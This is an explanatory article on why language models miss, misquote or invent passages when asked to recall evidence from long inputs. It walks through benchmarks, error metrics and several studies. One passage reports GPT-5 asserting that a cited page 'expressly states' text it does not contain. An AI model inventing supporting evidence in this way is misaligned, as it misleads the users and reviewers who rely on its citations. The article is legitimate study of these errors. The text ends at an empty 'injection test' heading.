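# Why language models miss and invent passages when asked to recall them from a long context

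## The recall prompt and the ways it can go wrong

A recall step is the part of a language model's output where it follows an instruction to write out relevant passages from its input, which it then uses to answer a question. People use recall steps on long inputs, such as contracts, case files or bundles of encyclopedia articles, where only a few sentences out of thousands matter.

When models write the list, they sometimes leave out a sentence that the answer depends on, copy an irrelevant one, or invent one in the same format as the genuine ones. Because the answer comes after the list, an error in the list can carry over into the answer. The measured rate of these errors depends on the model, the length of the input, and how researchers count them.

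### Language models and long inputs

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks, and a thousand of them make roughly 750 words of English. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Its developers set its internal numbers, called parameters, by training it on a very large body of text.

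The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both the input and its own output so far. A long context here means an input of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens, given to the model all at once. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models whose developers claimed windows of 32,000 to one million tokens, and almost all of them did worse as the input grew.

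Attention is the calculation that lets text far back in the context window affect the next token. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight and mixes in information from each in proportion to that weight. The model runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. To copy a sentence, it has to put its weight on the right sentence and then move along it token by token. An ordinary model has no separate copy function, so it produces a quotation as it does any other text, one probable token after another, with no guarantee that the result matches the source.

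### What a recall prompt looks like

*ALR²* (Li, Verga and colleagues, 2024) prints a two-stage recall prompt in full. In the first stage, the model gets the question, the documents, and the question again, with a request for all the sentences that are "important and relevant to answer the question", each starting with a dash. The second stage asks only for an answer based on the retrieved information.

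They also tried a "quotes first" prompt, adapted from Anthropic's user documentation and a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues. With this prompt, the model writes numbered quotes and the answer in a single output. The quotes-first prompt asks for exact quotes, whereas the two-stage prompt asks the model to retrieve sentences without requiring it to keep their wording. This difference affects how one should count errors.

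A third design avoids copying. In *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* (2024), Agrawal, Gao and Gajek instruct the model to list the numbers of the most relevant passages, and those passages then form a shorter context for a second prompt. The model can still choose the wrong passages, but it cannot misquote them because it does not write them out.

The purpose in each case is to turn a long problem into a short one. Li and colleagues got the idea from a test in which they hid random ten-letter passkeys in up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Most of the models could find one passkey at most lengths. When they had to find two and join them, which is easy in a short text, accuracy fell steeply as the text grew. If longer text harms retrieval less than reasoning, it makes sense for the model to list the relevant passages first and then reason from the list. This recall step may also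 help by putting the key information right before the answer. *Micro-Macro Retrieval* (2026) cites recent studies in which factual accuracy was higher the closer the key information was to the model's output. The list also gives a human reader something to check, provided the sentences on it are real.

### The two factors

Li and colleagues write the procedure as a product of two probabilities, summed over everything the model might recall:

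p(y | q, c) = Σ_z p(z | q, c) · p(y | z, q, c)

Here q is the question, c the context, z the list of recalled passages and y the answer. The left side is the probability that the model answers y, given the question and the context. The factor p(z | q, c) is the probability that the model writes the list z, and p(y | z, q, c) is the probability that it answers y after writing that list. The sum runs over every list the model could produce, good or bad.

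This equation is always true for a model that writes z and then y, because it is the ordinary rule for splitting a probability into cases. It does not imply that a recall step helps. In an invented example, a model writes a complete list 70 percent of the time. It answers correctly 90 percent of the time from a complete list and 30 percent of the time from an incomplete one, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the same model gets 75 percent right when it answers directly, the recall step lowers its accuracy by three percentage points, even though it does very well with a complete list. In practice, the model writes one list and answers from it, and nobody computes the sum over possible lists.

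Selection and copying errors arise in p(z | q, c). Reasoning errors arise in p(y | z, q, c), when the model has the right sentences but combines them incorrectly or answers from what it learned in training instead of from the input.

The c in p(y | z, q, c) means that the document stays in view while the model answers, so the model can in principle use a fact that its list lacks. Some designs remove the document. In System 2 Attention, another prompt that Li and colleagues tried, the model condenses the relevant content and the program then discards the earlier conversation. The answer then depends on p(y | z, q), so the model can't use a fact missing from z unless it happens to know it from training.

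### Questions that need several facts

A recall step has the most work to do when a question is multi-hop, meaning that its answer depends on facts in different places. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. One passage identifies the singer as Thom Yorke, and another gives his birth date. *HotpotQA* calls Yorke the bridge entity. The question does not name him, so a reader must get his name from one passage before knowing what to look up in the other.

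HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. For most of them, crowd workers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one linking to the other, and wrote a question that needed both. Other questions compare two similar things, such as the careers of two basketball players. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called the gold facts. In one version of the dataset, the model receives the two paragraphs containing the gold facts shuffled together with eight distractors, which are paragraphs it does not need. Yang and colleagues chose the distractors by searching for paragraphs that share words with the question, so many of them look relevant.

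Annotators choose the gold facts, and they sometimes mark sentences that aren't needed to answer the question. For a question about the dead singer of Mother Love Bone, they marked five sentences, one of which contains little more than the fact that the band formed in Seattle in 1987. A model that omits this sentence can still answer the question. Yang and colleagues also checked the development set, the portion that most later studies use, and found that about 8 percent of its questions are not truly multi-hop, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model combined two passages.

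2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) has longer chains. According to *Locate Then Ask* (2022), each question comes with ten paragraphs, as in HotpotQA, but takes two to four hops, with supporting facts in two to four of the paragraphs. MuSiQue (Trivedi et al., 2022) chains single-hop questions into questions of two to four hops, so that each step needs the answer to the one before.

These datasets all have short inputs, since ten paragraphs come to a few thousand tokens at most. The RULER benchmark of Hsieh and colleagues lengthens inputs by mixing the gold paragraphs with others drawn at random from the same dataset, until the input reaches a chosen size between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. It uses 500 test examples at each size. RULER pads HotpotQA this way, and also SQuAD, whose questions need only one paragraph. Researchers can pad 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue with the same method.

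Padding HotpotQA with random paragraphs controls the length of the context well, but its difficulty much less. A random paragraph is usually about a different subject, whereas a real case file is full of near-duplicates. *Eliciting In-context Retrieval and Reasoning for Long-context Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an earlier benchmark, LOFT, led to overestimates of what models can do because its contexts were too simple. The paper's own benchmark adds confounding passages chosen by strong search systems. A result on randomly padded HotpotQA is therefore more likely to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it.

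### The Apple Remote

One question from HotpotQA asks which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that Apple first designed the remote to work with. Li and colleagues gave it to Command-R, a 35-billion-parameter Cohere model from 2024, using the two-stage prompt. The model's results are now dated, but the example shows every important error in two sentences.

The first of the three gold facts is that Apple released the remote in or after October 2005. The second is that the remote was meant for the Front Row media program on the iMac G5. The third, from the article on Front Row, is that the software is "controlled by an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys". The right answer is "keyboard function keys".

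Command-R recalled two sentences. The first says the Apple Remote was "originally designed to interact with the Front Row media program". The second describes the Siri Remote as "released in tandem with the fourth generation Apple TV" and says it also works with Front Row. The model then answered "Siri Remote".

Li and colleagues mark up the recalled text by origin. A wavy underline marks information that agrees with the gold facts, a plain underline marks text that is in the long context but outside the gold facts, and red marks what the model invented. This sorting can be checked against the source articles. The sentence on Front Row agrees with a gold fact. The clause about the fourth-generation Apple TV is also real text. When Sui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TIMA*, put the same question to a model with a search engine, the first result was an article on the Siri Remote that contains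 this clause. The excerpt they print describes a remote made for the Siri-capable Apple TV and does not mention Front Row, which leaves the claim of compatibility as the invention. That claim is also historically false, since Apple had dropped Front Row in 2011 and the Siri Remote appeared in 2015.

The example contains four errors, and they call for different remedies.

An omission is a needed fact that the model leaves off the list. Command-R left out the sentence about the keyboard function keys, which contains the answer. It also left out the release date, but that did no harm.

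A wrong passage is text that is in the input but does not help answer the question. The Siri Remote article is an example, although it looks relevant because it is about another Apple remote control.

Rewording occurs when the model restates a real sentence in other words. For example, Command-R wrote "the Apple Remote" where the source has "the device", and the source goes on to mention the iMac G5 and later Macintosh computers. The restatement is accurate, but a lawyer who needs the exact clause would count it as an error, while someone who wants the answer to a quiz question would not.

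The model can also mix unsupported content with real content. The sentence about the Siri Remote joins a true clause to a false one, and the true clause makes the whole sentence more believable. A reader who searches the document for "released in tandem" will find it. But a passage supports the claim attached to it only if it establishes that claim when read alone, and the Siri Remote passage does not establish that the remote works with Front Row.

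Given this list, "Siri Remote" is the reasonable answer. In the second stage, the model reasoned soundly from bad evidence, although the document was still in view and contained the correct sentence. A similar error appears in the documentation of DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, where a sample run on almost the same question ends by stating that the Apple Remote and the Siri Remote can control Front Row. This is a single example, but it suggests that more than one model is prone to guessing the Siri Remote.

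### Where the passages come from

In external retrieval, unlike in a recall step, a search system outside the model finds the passages. Li and colleagues adapted their equation from the one for external retrieval, p(y | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(y | z, q), in which a separate retriever with its own parameters supplies the passage z. A search system returns stored text, so it can return the wrong text, but it does not write new sentences. In the run that Sui and colleagues print, a search for information about Front Row ranked the Siri Remote article first. A second search found the Front Row article, and the model then wrote that an Apple Remote or the keyboard function keys control Front Row.

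Reciting trained knowledge is different again, because the model has no document. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM, a Google model of that period, only the questions from HotpotQA. In one condition the model reasoned step by step from trained knowledge, and in the other it could search Wikipedia as it went. They then read 50 wrong answers from each condition. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the failures without search and none of those with it. With search, 23 percent of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47 percent came from faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in a loop.

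In a recall step, the source text is in the input, as in external retrieval, but the model generates the passages itself, as it does when it recites. It can also mix text from the input with text memorized in training. Wikipedia is usually in the training data, so Command-R could have produced the clause about the Apple TV without using the input. Researchers can't tell where a sentence came from by reading it alone. They have to compare it with the input, and even if it matches, the model may have either copied it or memorized it in training.

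### Three measures and a worked case

Evidence recall is the share of gold facts that appear in what the model wrote out. The fabrication rate is the share of supposedly recalled sentences that are not in the input. Li and colleagues, who call it the hallucination rate, compute it as

1 − (1/N) · Σ_i 1{z_i ∈ c_i}

where N is the number of recalled sentences over all the test questions, z_i is one such sentence, c_i is the input it should have come from, and the term in braces is 1 if the sentence is in that input and 0 if it is not. Everything depends on what "in" means. Strict match is the rule that a sentence counts as genuine only if the same wording is in the input. The exact match score concerns the final answers and has nothing to do with the passages: it is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer.

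Suppose a document contains the sentences "Ada Finch founded the Orley Clock Museum in 1931" and "Finch grew up in Tarrow, a fishing town on the north coast", and somewhere else "Tom Vell, the first curator, came from Besk". The question is "In which town did the museum's founder grow up?" The first two sentences are the gold facts, and the reference answer is "Tarrow". A model recalls four sentences and answers "the town of Tarrow".

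| Recalled sentence | Strict match | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch founded the Orley Clock Museum in 1931. | genuine | genuine |
| The founder spent her childhood in Tarrow. | fabricated | genuine |
| Tom Vell, the first curator, came from Besk. | genuine | genuine |
| Finch and Vell married in 1935. | fabricated | fabricated |

Under strict match, the fabrication rate is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent, because the second sentence, a faithful paraphrase, counts as a fabrication just as the made-up marriage does. Evidence recall is also 50 percent, because only one of the two gold facts appears word for word. Judged by meaning, the fabrication rate falls to 25 percent and evidence recall rises to 100 percent. The exact match score for this question is 0, because "the town of Tarrow" is not the same string as "Tarrow".

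The sentence about Vell passes both tests but is useless, so the fabrication rate does not detect wrong passages. A model that copied out the entire document would have perfect evidence recall and no fabrications, and one that recalled nothing would also have no fabrications. Evidence recall and the fabrication rate therefore need to be reported together, preferably with a count of the recalled sentences.

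Real evaluations also mark correct answers wrong, as in the invented case. Of the answers marked wrong that Yao and colleagues read, 28 to 29 percent were right but did not match the label precisely. *When Context Overwhelms*, a comparison of long-context and retrieval-based question answering, reported an exact match score of 0.0 in every configuration because its reasoning models wrote long, multi-step outputs. RULER uses a looser test, which checks only whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. That test would accept "the town of Tarrow", but it would also accept an output that names three towns, as long as one of them is Tarrow.

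In the Apple Remote example, strict matching gives a fabrication rate of 100 percent and an evidence recall of zero, because neither recalled sentence keeps the wording of the source. If we match by meaning instead, one of the two sentences is fabricated, and the list covers one of the three gold facts if we overlook the missing iMac. Li and colleagues print one gold fact with the word "iPhone", although the software relied on iPhoto, so a model that wrote the correct name would fail a strict match. They report a fabrication rate of 61 percent for Command-R on HotpotQA as a whole, but they don't specify in their definition how much rewording a match allows.

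## How often models miss or invent the passages they are asked for

The 61 percent fabrication rate for Command-R is an average over six input lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues padded HotpotQA questions as RULER does and measured the fabrication rate and evidence recall at each length.

| Command-R with the two-stage prompt | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
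| Fabrication rate (%) | 66.6 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 61.1 |
| Evidence recall (%) | 27.4 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 22.3 | 34.1 |

Overall, about three in five of the sentences Command-R listed had no match in the input, and about two in three of the gold facts were missing from its lists. The lists were long enough to hold them, since Command-R wrote an average of 7.5 sentences per question across HotpotQA and SQuAD, and a HotpotQA question has two to six gold facts.

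The fabrication rate falls until 16K and then climbs again, so that the rates at 4K and 128K are almost the same. If length were the main cause of the inventions, the rate would rise as the input got longer. An input of 4,000 tokens is only about 3,000 words, so a model that fails on two thirds of its sentences at that length has some problem other than a long document. The clearest sign of harm from length is in the second row, where evidence recall drops by almost half between 64K and 128K.

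The matching rule may account for much of the rest. The two-stage prompt does not ask for exact wording, so under a strict match each paraphrased gold fact would count as a fabrication and also lower evidence recall. This would also explain why the two rows tend to move in opposite directions. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the unmatched sentences were paraphrases. If their match was strict, at most 61 percent of the listed sentences were invented, and the content of at least 34 percent of the gold facts reached the list. After they trained the model to copy, the share of sentences counted as fabricated fell below 1 percent, so the matching program does recognize copied sentences.

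### Why the passkey scores were so much higher

Models did far better on the passkey tests of Li and colleagues, which covered GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Command-R-Plus. Most of them found a single passkey at most lengths. Command-R, a smaller relative of Command-R-Plus, took a similar set of tests, in which a sentence giving a "special magic number" for some word sits among essays by the programmer Paul Graham. It answered 94.6 percent correctly at 4K, 88.0 percent at 128K, and 92.0 percent overall.

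These tests are easier than HotpotQA because the hidden sentence looks nothing like the text around it, the question repeats its key word, and the model has to copy only a number or a string of letters, which it can't paraphrase. In HotpotQA, a gold fact looks like every other encyclopedia sentence in the input, and the second fact in a chain may share no words with the question. A high passkey score therefore shows that the model can retrieve text from a distant part of the input, but not that it can choose the right sentences or copy them faithfully.

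When Command-R-Plus had to join two passkeys and answer directly, it was right 70 percent of the time at 16K, 16 percent at 32K, and never at 64K or 128K. When it first listed the relevant sentences, it scored 84 percent at 16K, 86 percent at 32K, and 56 percent at 64K, but still zero at 128K.

### Rewording when the prompt allows it

More recent models also reword their quotations if the prompt doesn't require exact quotes. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, tested this as part of a project to help teachers draft education plans for children with disabilities. They gave four cloud models ten synthetic interviews and asked for a list of the parent's concerns, each with a quote. They told the models to draw the concerns from the parent's own words, but not that the quotes had to be exact.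 They counted a quote as verbatim if it appeared in the transcript after the program removed spaces and standardized the characters.

DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted verbatim in 38 of 40 cases (95.0 percent), Llama 4 Maverick in 34 of 36 (94.4 percent), GPT-5.4 in 15 of 32 (46.9 percent) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 13 of 32 (40.6 percent). When Chen and Ou also ignored differences in punctuation, the rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both rose to 59.4 percent.

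The interviews came from a pool that averaged about 1,800 characters, or a page or two, so length does not explain these results. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.4 had a fabrication rate of 53 percent, not far below Command-R's 61 percent. GPT-5.4 more likely tidied up spoken language than invented half of what parents said, although Chen and Ou do not report how many of the unmatched quotes kept their meaning. The samples are also small, and with 32 quotes, a single quote changes the rate by three percentage points.

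A count of invented passages can include text that the model copied. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions about Canadian federal law, with answers that quote the statutes. When they read the quotes by hand, they found that Nemotron, the Nvidia model that wrote the answers, often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text in between. Lawyers quote this way too, but a search for the whole string would find no match, and the quote would be counted as fabricated.

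Xu and colleagues therefore test each quote against a series of increasingly loose rules. A quote can match the statute character for character, after the program standardizes spacing and formatting, or after it strips quotation marks and section notes. A quote also matches if it consists of separate pieces that each occur word for word in the statute. The program labels a quote partial if it finds at least half of the pieces but not all, and unsupported if it finds fewer.

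### Quoting a law without the text

In the same Canadian study, Xu and colleagues tested how models quote a statute when its text is missing from their input. They gave 195 questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and to a version they had fine-tuned on their own data. Each model answered once with the statute and once without it.

| Model and input | Quotes | Verbatim (%) | Verbatim or traceable in pieces (%) | Unsupported (%) |
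|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with statute | 57 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, without statute | 184 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Fine-tuned, with statute | 344 | 68.9 | 80.2 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuned, without statute | 273 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 83.2 |

Without the statute in the input, both models still produced quotes, most of which were not in the law. The looser rules would have matched quotes that were lightly edited or stitched together, so these were fully invented. With the statute included, about one in five quotes was still unsupported.

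The comparison also helps show whether a correct quote came from the input or from the model's memory, which was unclear in the Apple Remote example. The original Qwen3-4B could reproduce almost nothing from these statutes without having them in its input, so most of its correct quotes when it did have them must have come from the input. This may not hold for a large model quoting Wikipedia, which it has probably seen many times in training.

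When the statute was supplied, fine-tuning barely changed the share of quotes that were unsupported, but the model wrote six times as many quotes. The number of unsupported quotes therefore rose from about 12 to about 67 over the same 195 questions, an increase that a lawyer who has to check every quote would notice more than the rate.

### Clinical quotations in 2026

The most detailed count for recent models comes from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models from six companies 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes, along with sections of four American clinical guidelines. The prompt required each model to answer in two or three short sentences and attach to every claim a short passage copied word for word from a named section. GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from particular subsections of the guidelines,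 so the answers were known to be in the source.

Unlike in a recall step, the model here writes each claim first and its quote immediately afterwards. In both cases, the model must find a passage in its input and copy it exactly.

Zhang and colleagues check the answers in stages. A program splits each answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that state a checkable clinical claim, which form the denominator for all later stages. The program then checks whether the answer gives a quote for each claim and searches for that quote in the section the answer names. It accepts an exact match, a match after standardizing details such as capitals, dashes and reference marks, or a quote with an ellipsis if its pieces appear in the right order.

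In the last stage, a language model judges whether the quotes that passed the search establish all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it. The model is given only those quotes, the question and the claim. The claim has full support only if the quotes establish every point in it. The table shows results for ten of the fourteen models. Its last column reports a second search, which Zhang and colleagues ran afterwards.

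| Model | Quotes that are verbatim (%) | Claims with a verbatim quote (%) | Claims with full support (%) | Claims with full support after a second search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
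| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.8 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.2 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

The first column is a share of quotes and the others are shares of claims. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes were in the guidelines, and the 2 percent missing from the second column are claims it made without a quote.

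For the larger models in this test, invented quotations have almost disappeared. The common failure now is a real quotation that does not support the whole claim. In one example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote from the guideline covered the dose and the purpose but did not mention the twelfth week. Of the 401 Opus 5 claims that the quotes did not fully support, 347 added some detail missing from the quote. The quotes supported no part of the claim in only two cases.

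The instruction may also matter a lot. GPT-5.4's quotes were verbatim 97.4 percent of the time here, where the prompt required exact copying, compared with 46.9 percent in Chen and Ou's interviews. The language and the task also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

The small models still had trouble copying text exactly. Only 44.8 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the guideline character for character, and another 23.9 percent matched after the program standardized the formatting. Zhang and colleagues accepted both groups, which gave Haiku a fabrication rate of 31 percent. Accepting only exact matches would have raised it to 55 percent. Even the lower figure is not all invention, because a genuine quote fails the check if the model names the wrong section.

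Some low scores also come from where the models put their quotes. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its quotes at the end of the answer, but in the main count each quote is matched only to the nearest claim before it. If a quote can be matched to up to five preceding claims, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims with a verbatim quote rises from 36.3 to 63.2 percent.

### Real quotes that prove too little

When a quote supports only part of a claim, the missing detail may be elsewhere in the input, or the model may have made it up. Zhang and colleagues used the second search to check which. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each claim that had partial support and an added detail, along with all the guideline sections the original model had read. DeepSeek had to copy out a passage stating the missing part, and a program checked that the passage appeared in those sections.

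For Opus 5, this search found a passage for 316 of 345 such claims, which raised the share with full support from 37.1 to 85.1 percent. Most of the added details therefore seem to have come from the guidelines. In the terms of the Apple Remote example, these errors are omissions, because the model used a fact from the input but did not quote the sentence it came from.

The 85.1 percent is probably a little too high. The program confirmed that each new passage was in the guidelines, but no separate judge checked whether the claim had full support. The search could do less for the small models, because many of their claims had no usable quote to begin with.

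Part of the shortfall also comes from the prompt, which asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". In a second version, Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes". Full support rose from 37.1 to 54.0 percent for Opus 5 and from 75.6 to 88.2 percent for GPT-5.4, and quotes became about a quarter longer on average. A sizable gap remained for most models.

Sentence length explains another part of the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. More than half of the Opus 5 claims that had a verbatim quote were at least 35 words long, and only 28.1 percent of those were fully supported, compared with 59.3 percent of its claims under 25 words. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 72.1 percent for the long claims and 81.0 percent for the short ones. A single quote has to support more when the sentence is long, but Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

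The percentages vary somewhat between runs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and 43.2 percent, both above the published 37.1 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3 and 78.5 percent.

A bigger limitation for this report is that the inputs were short. DeepSeek V4 Flash had already picked out the relevant sections, about four per question, and every model received the same selection, so none had to search the full guidelines. The near-perfect copying in the table therefore does not show how accurately the same models would quote from a case file of 100,000 tokens.

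### Can a model tell whether a passage supports a claim?

The clinical study relies on a language model to judge support, which is a reason for caution. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on American legal citations. Each model read a paragraph from a court opinion or legal brief, along with the text of the page it cited, and decided whether the page supported the claim. Verma had replaced some citations with ones to unrelated cases. In others, he had changed only the page number, so the model saw a different page of the same case.

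The models caught between 93 and 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting caught 60 percent in opinions and 82 percent in briefs. Some models rejected citations more readily than others, including valid ones. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, at 60.6 percent, but it also rejected 34.9 percent of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4.1 percent of the valid citations but caught 36.5 percent of the wrong pages.

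Verma then looked at the explanations GPT-5 gave when it accepted a wrong page. In about two thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. In one case, the claim was about a rule that courts must read statements in context, and the cited page was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 attributed to that page a sentence about judging misrepresentations in context.

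Here the model invented a passage even though the input was short and contained the real text. Verma asked for a verdict, and the model invented the passage while justifying it, so this isn't strictly a recall error. The two-thirds figure covers only the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, so it isn't a general fabrication rate. A few of those pages may have supported the claim by chance. Legal analysts who labeled a sample of citations without seeing the answers agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time.

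Verma tested a stricter prompt that told the models to look for any quoted words on the page and not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase were there. With this prompt, GPT-5 caught 68.8 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.9 percent of valid citations, up from 11.6 percent.

If the judge in the clinical study made the same mistake, it would accept quotes that are merely on the right subject, and the true support rates would be lower than the table shows. But a small human check suggests that the judge was, if anything, slightly too strict. Two of the researchers labeled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's decisions. Both agreed with all 30 cases in which the judge had found full support. Of the 30 it had rated as partial, they thought four or five deserved full support.

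The share of quoted claims rated as fully supported still depends on the judge. With Grok 4.3 as judge, it fell from 76.9 to 64.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 37.8 to 29.6 percent for Opus 5. GPT-5.4 stayed far ahead under either judge, so the difference between the two models is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Invented answers in long documents

The largest of these counts for inputs of realistic length measures a different kind of invention. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 200,000 tokens of documents in the input. Roig works at Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses.

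Roig's program fills a database with made-up facts and uses templates to produce documents from it, so the correct answer to every question is known. Some are trap questions about a person or thing that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The correct response to these is to say that the information is missing, and any specific answer counts as a fabrication.

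These rates are for invented answers, so they are not comparable with the rates for invented quotations. A model can make up an answer without quoting anything, and it can answer correctly while misquoting the source. The questions from HotpotQA and the clinical guidelines also had answers in the source, whereas Roig's traps have none. The closest equivalent to these traps in a recall step would be asking for passages on a subject the document never mentions.

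Roig ran each model at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The table shows each model's results at the temperature where it invented the fewest answers. The median row covers the eleven models that Roig tested at all three lengths.

| Invented answers to trap questions (%) | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested at that length | 1.2 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
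| Median of the same eleven models | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |

Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length. The rates in the top row also rise, but they come from different models. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at 32K and 128K but did not take the 200K test, where Qwen3 Next 80B had the lowest. Qwen3 Next's rate rose by only about three percentage points over the whole range. Among the eleven models with complete results, the median rate hardly changed between 32K and 128K, then almost doubled at 200K. A low rate on a shorter input does not guarantee a low rate on a longer one. GLM 4.6 had one of the lowest rates at 32K and by far the highest at 200K.

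At any given context length, the choice of model mattered more than anything else Roig varied. At 32K, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2 to 78.3 percent across all 35 models, with a median of about 25 percent. A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them often. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered about nine in ten of the ordinary single-document questions correctly, but on the trap questions Llama invented an answer 49.5 percent of the time and GLM only 3.4 percent.

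This matters for anyone who uses a passkey test to choose a model for long documents. These tests always include the passkey, so they can't show what a model does when it is absent. Roig tested only open models, around the end of 2025, so the rates don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026.

### From error rates to causes and wrong answers

All of these figures measure how common an error is under a particular matching rule. They are useful for comparing models given the same prompt and input, and for estimating how many quotes a person will have to correct. Comparisons between studies are much weaker. Command-R's 61 percent in 2024 and Opus 5's zero invented quotes in 2026 are weak evidence of large progress, because Command-R was given inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and allowed to reword, while Opus 5 was given a handful of relevant sections and told not to reword.

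An error rate also doesn't identify the cause of the errors. As Li and colleagues padded their inputs, the documents became longer, the number of distractors grew, and the distance between the gold facts and the question could change too. Even if Command-R's errors had risen steadily with length, readers could not have told from the table which of these changes was responsible. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

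These rates don't measure the accuracy of the final answer. Command-R had almost the same fabrication rate at 4K and 128K, but its exact match score with the same prompt was 58.8 percent at 4K and 44.8 percent at 128K. In the clinical study, a claim may still be correct when its quote leaves out a detail, and the second search suggests that many of these claims were at least faithful to the guidelines.

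## Controlled tests that separate finding, copying and length

To recall a passage, a model has to determine which passage is needed, find it in the input and copy it. Researchers can test these steps one at a time with artificial inputs.

### Looking up a value after solving a problem

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) put a large lookup table in the prompt. Each row pairs a key, which is a number, with a value, which is a random string of ten letters and digits. In the direct version of the task, the prompt states the key and the model has to write the value. In the reasoning version, the model must first solve a maths problem to get the key. The inputs ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and only the number of rows changed with length.

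Because the values are random, a wrong one can't be a paraphrase and a right one can't come from training.

| Correct values (%) | Key stated, 4K–32K | After reasoning, 4K–32K | Key stated, 64K–128K | After reasoning, 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 11.9 |
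| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 82.2 | 47.6 | 43.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 72.9 | 53.4 | 37.0 | 14.9 |

Every model did much worse when it had to solve a problem first, although the models still solved most of the maths problems. Llama lost two thirds of its accuracy on the shorter inputs. Qwen3-8B lost about a quarter in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The extra text can't have made the input much longer. Qwen3-8B with thinking wrote only 393 more tokens on average in the reasoning version, while the table was up to 32,000 tokens long. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning distracts the model, because it puts closely related text between the table and the answer. In a maths problem, much of that text is numbers that look like keys.

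Some of the loss occurred because the models did not attempt a lookup. On the shorter inputs, R1-Distill attempted to look up a value in only 41 percent of the cases where it had solved the problem, and ProLong in 66 percent. Llama did so in 96 percent, so most of its errors came from failed lookups.

### The injection test

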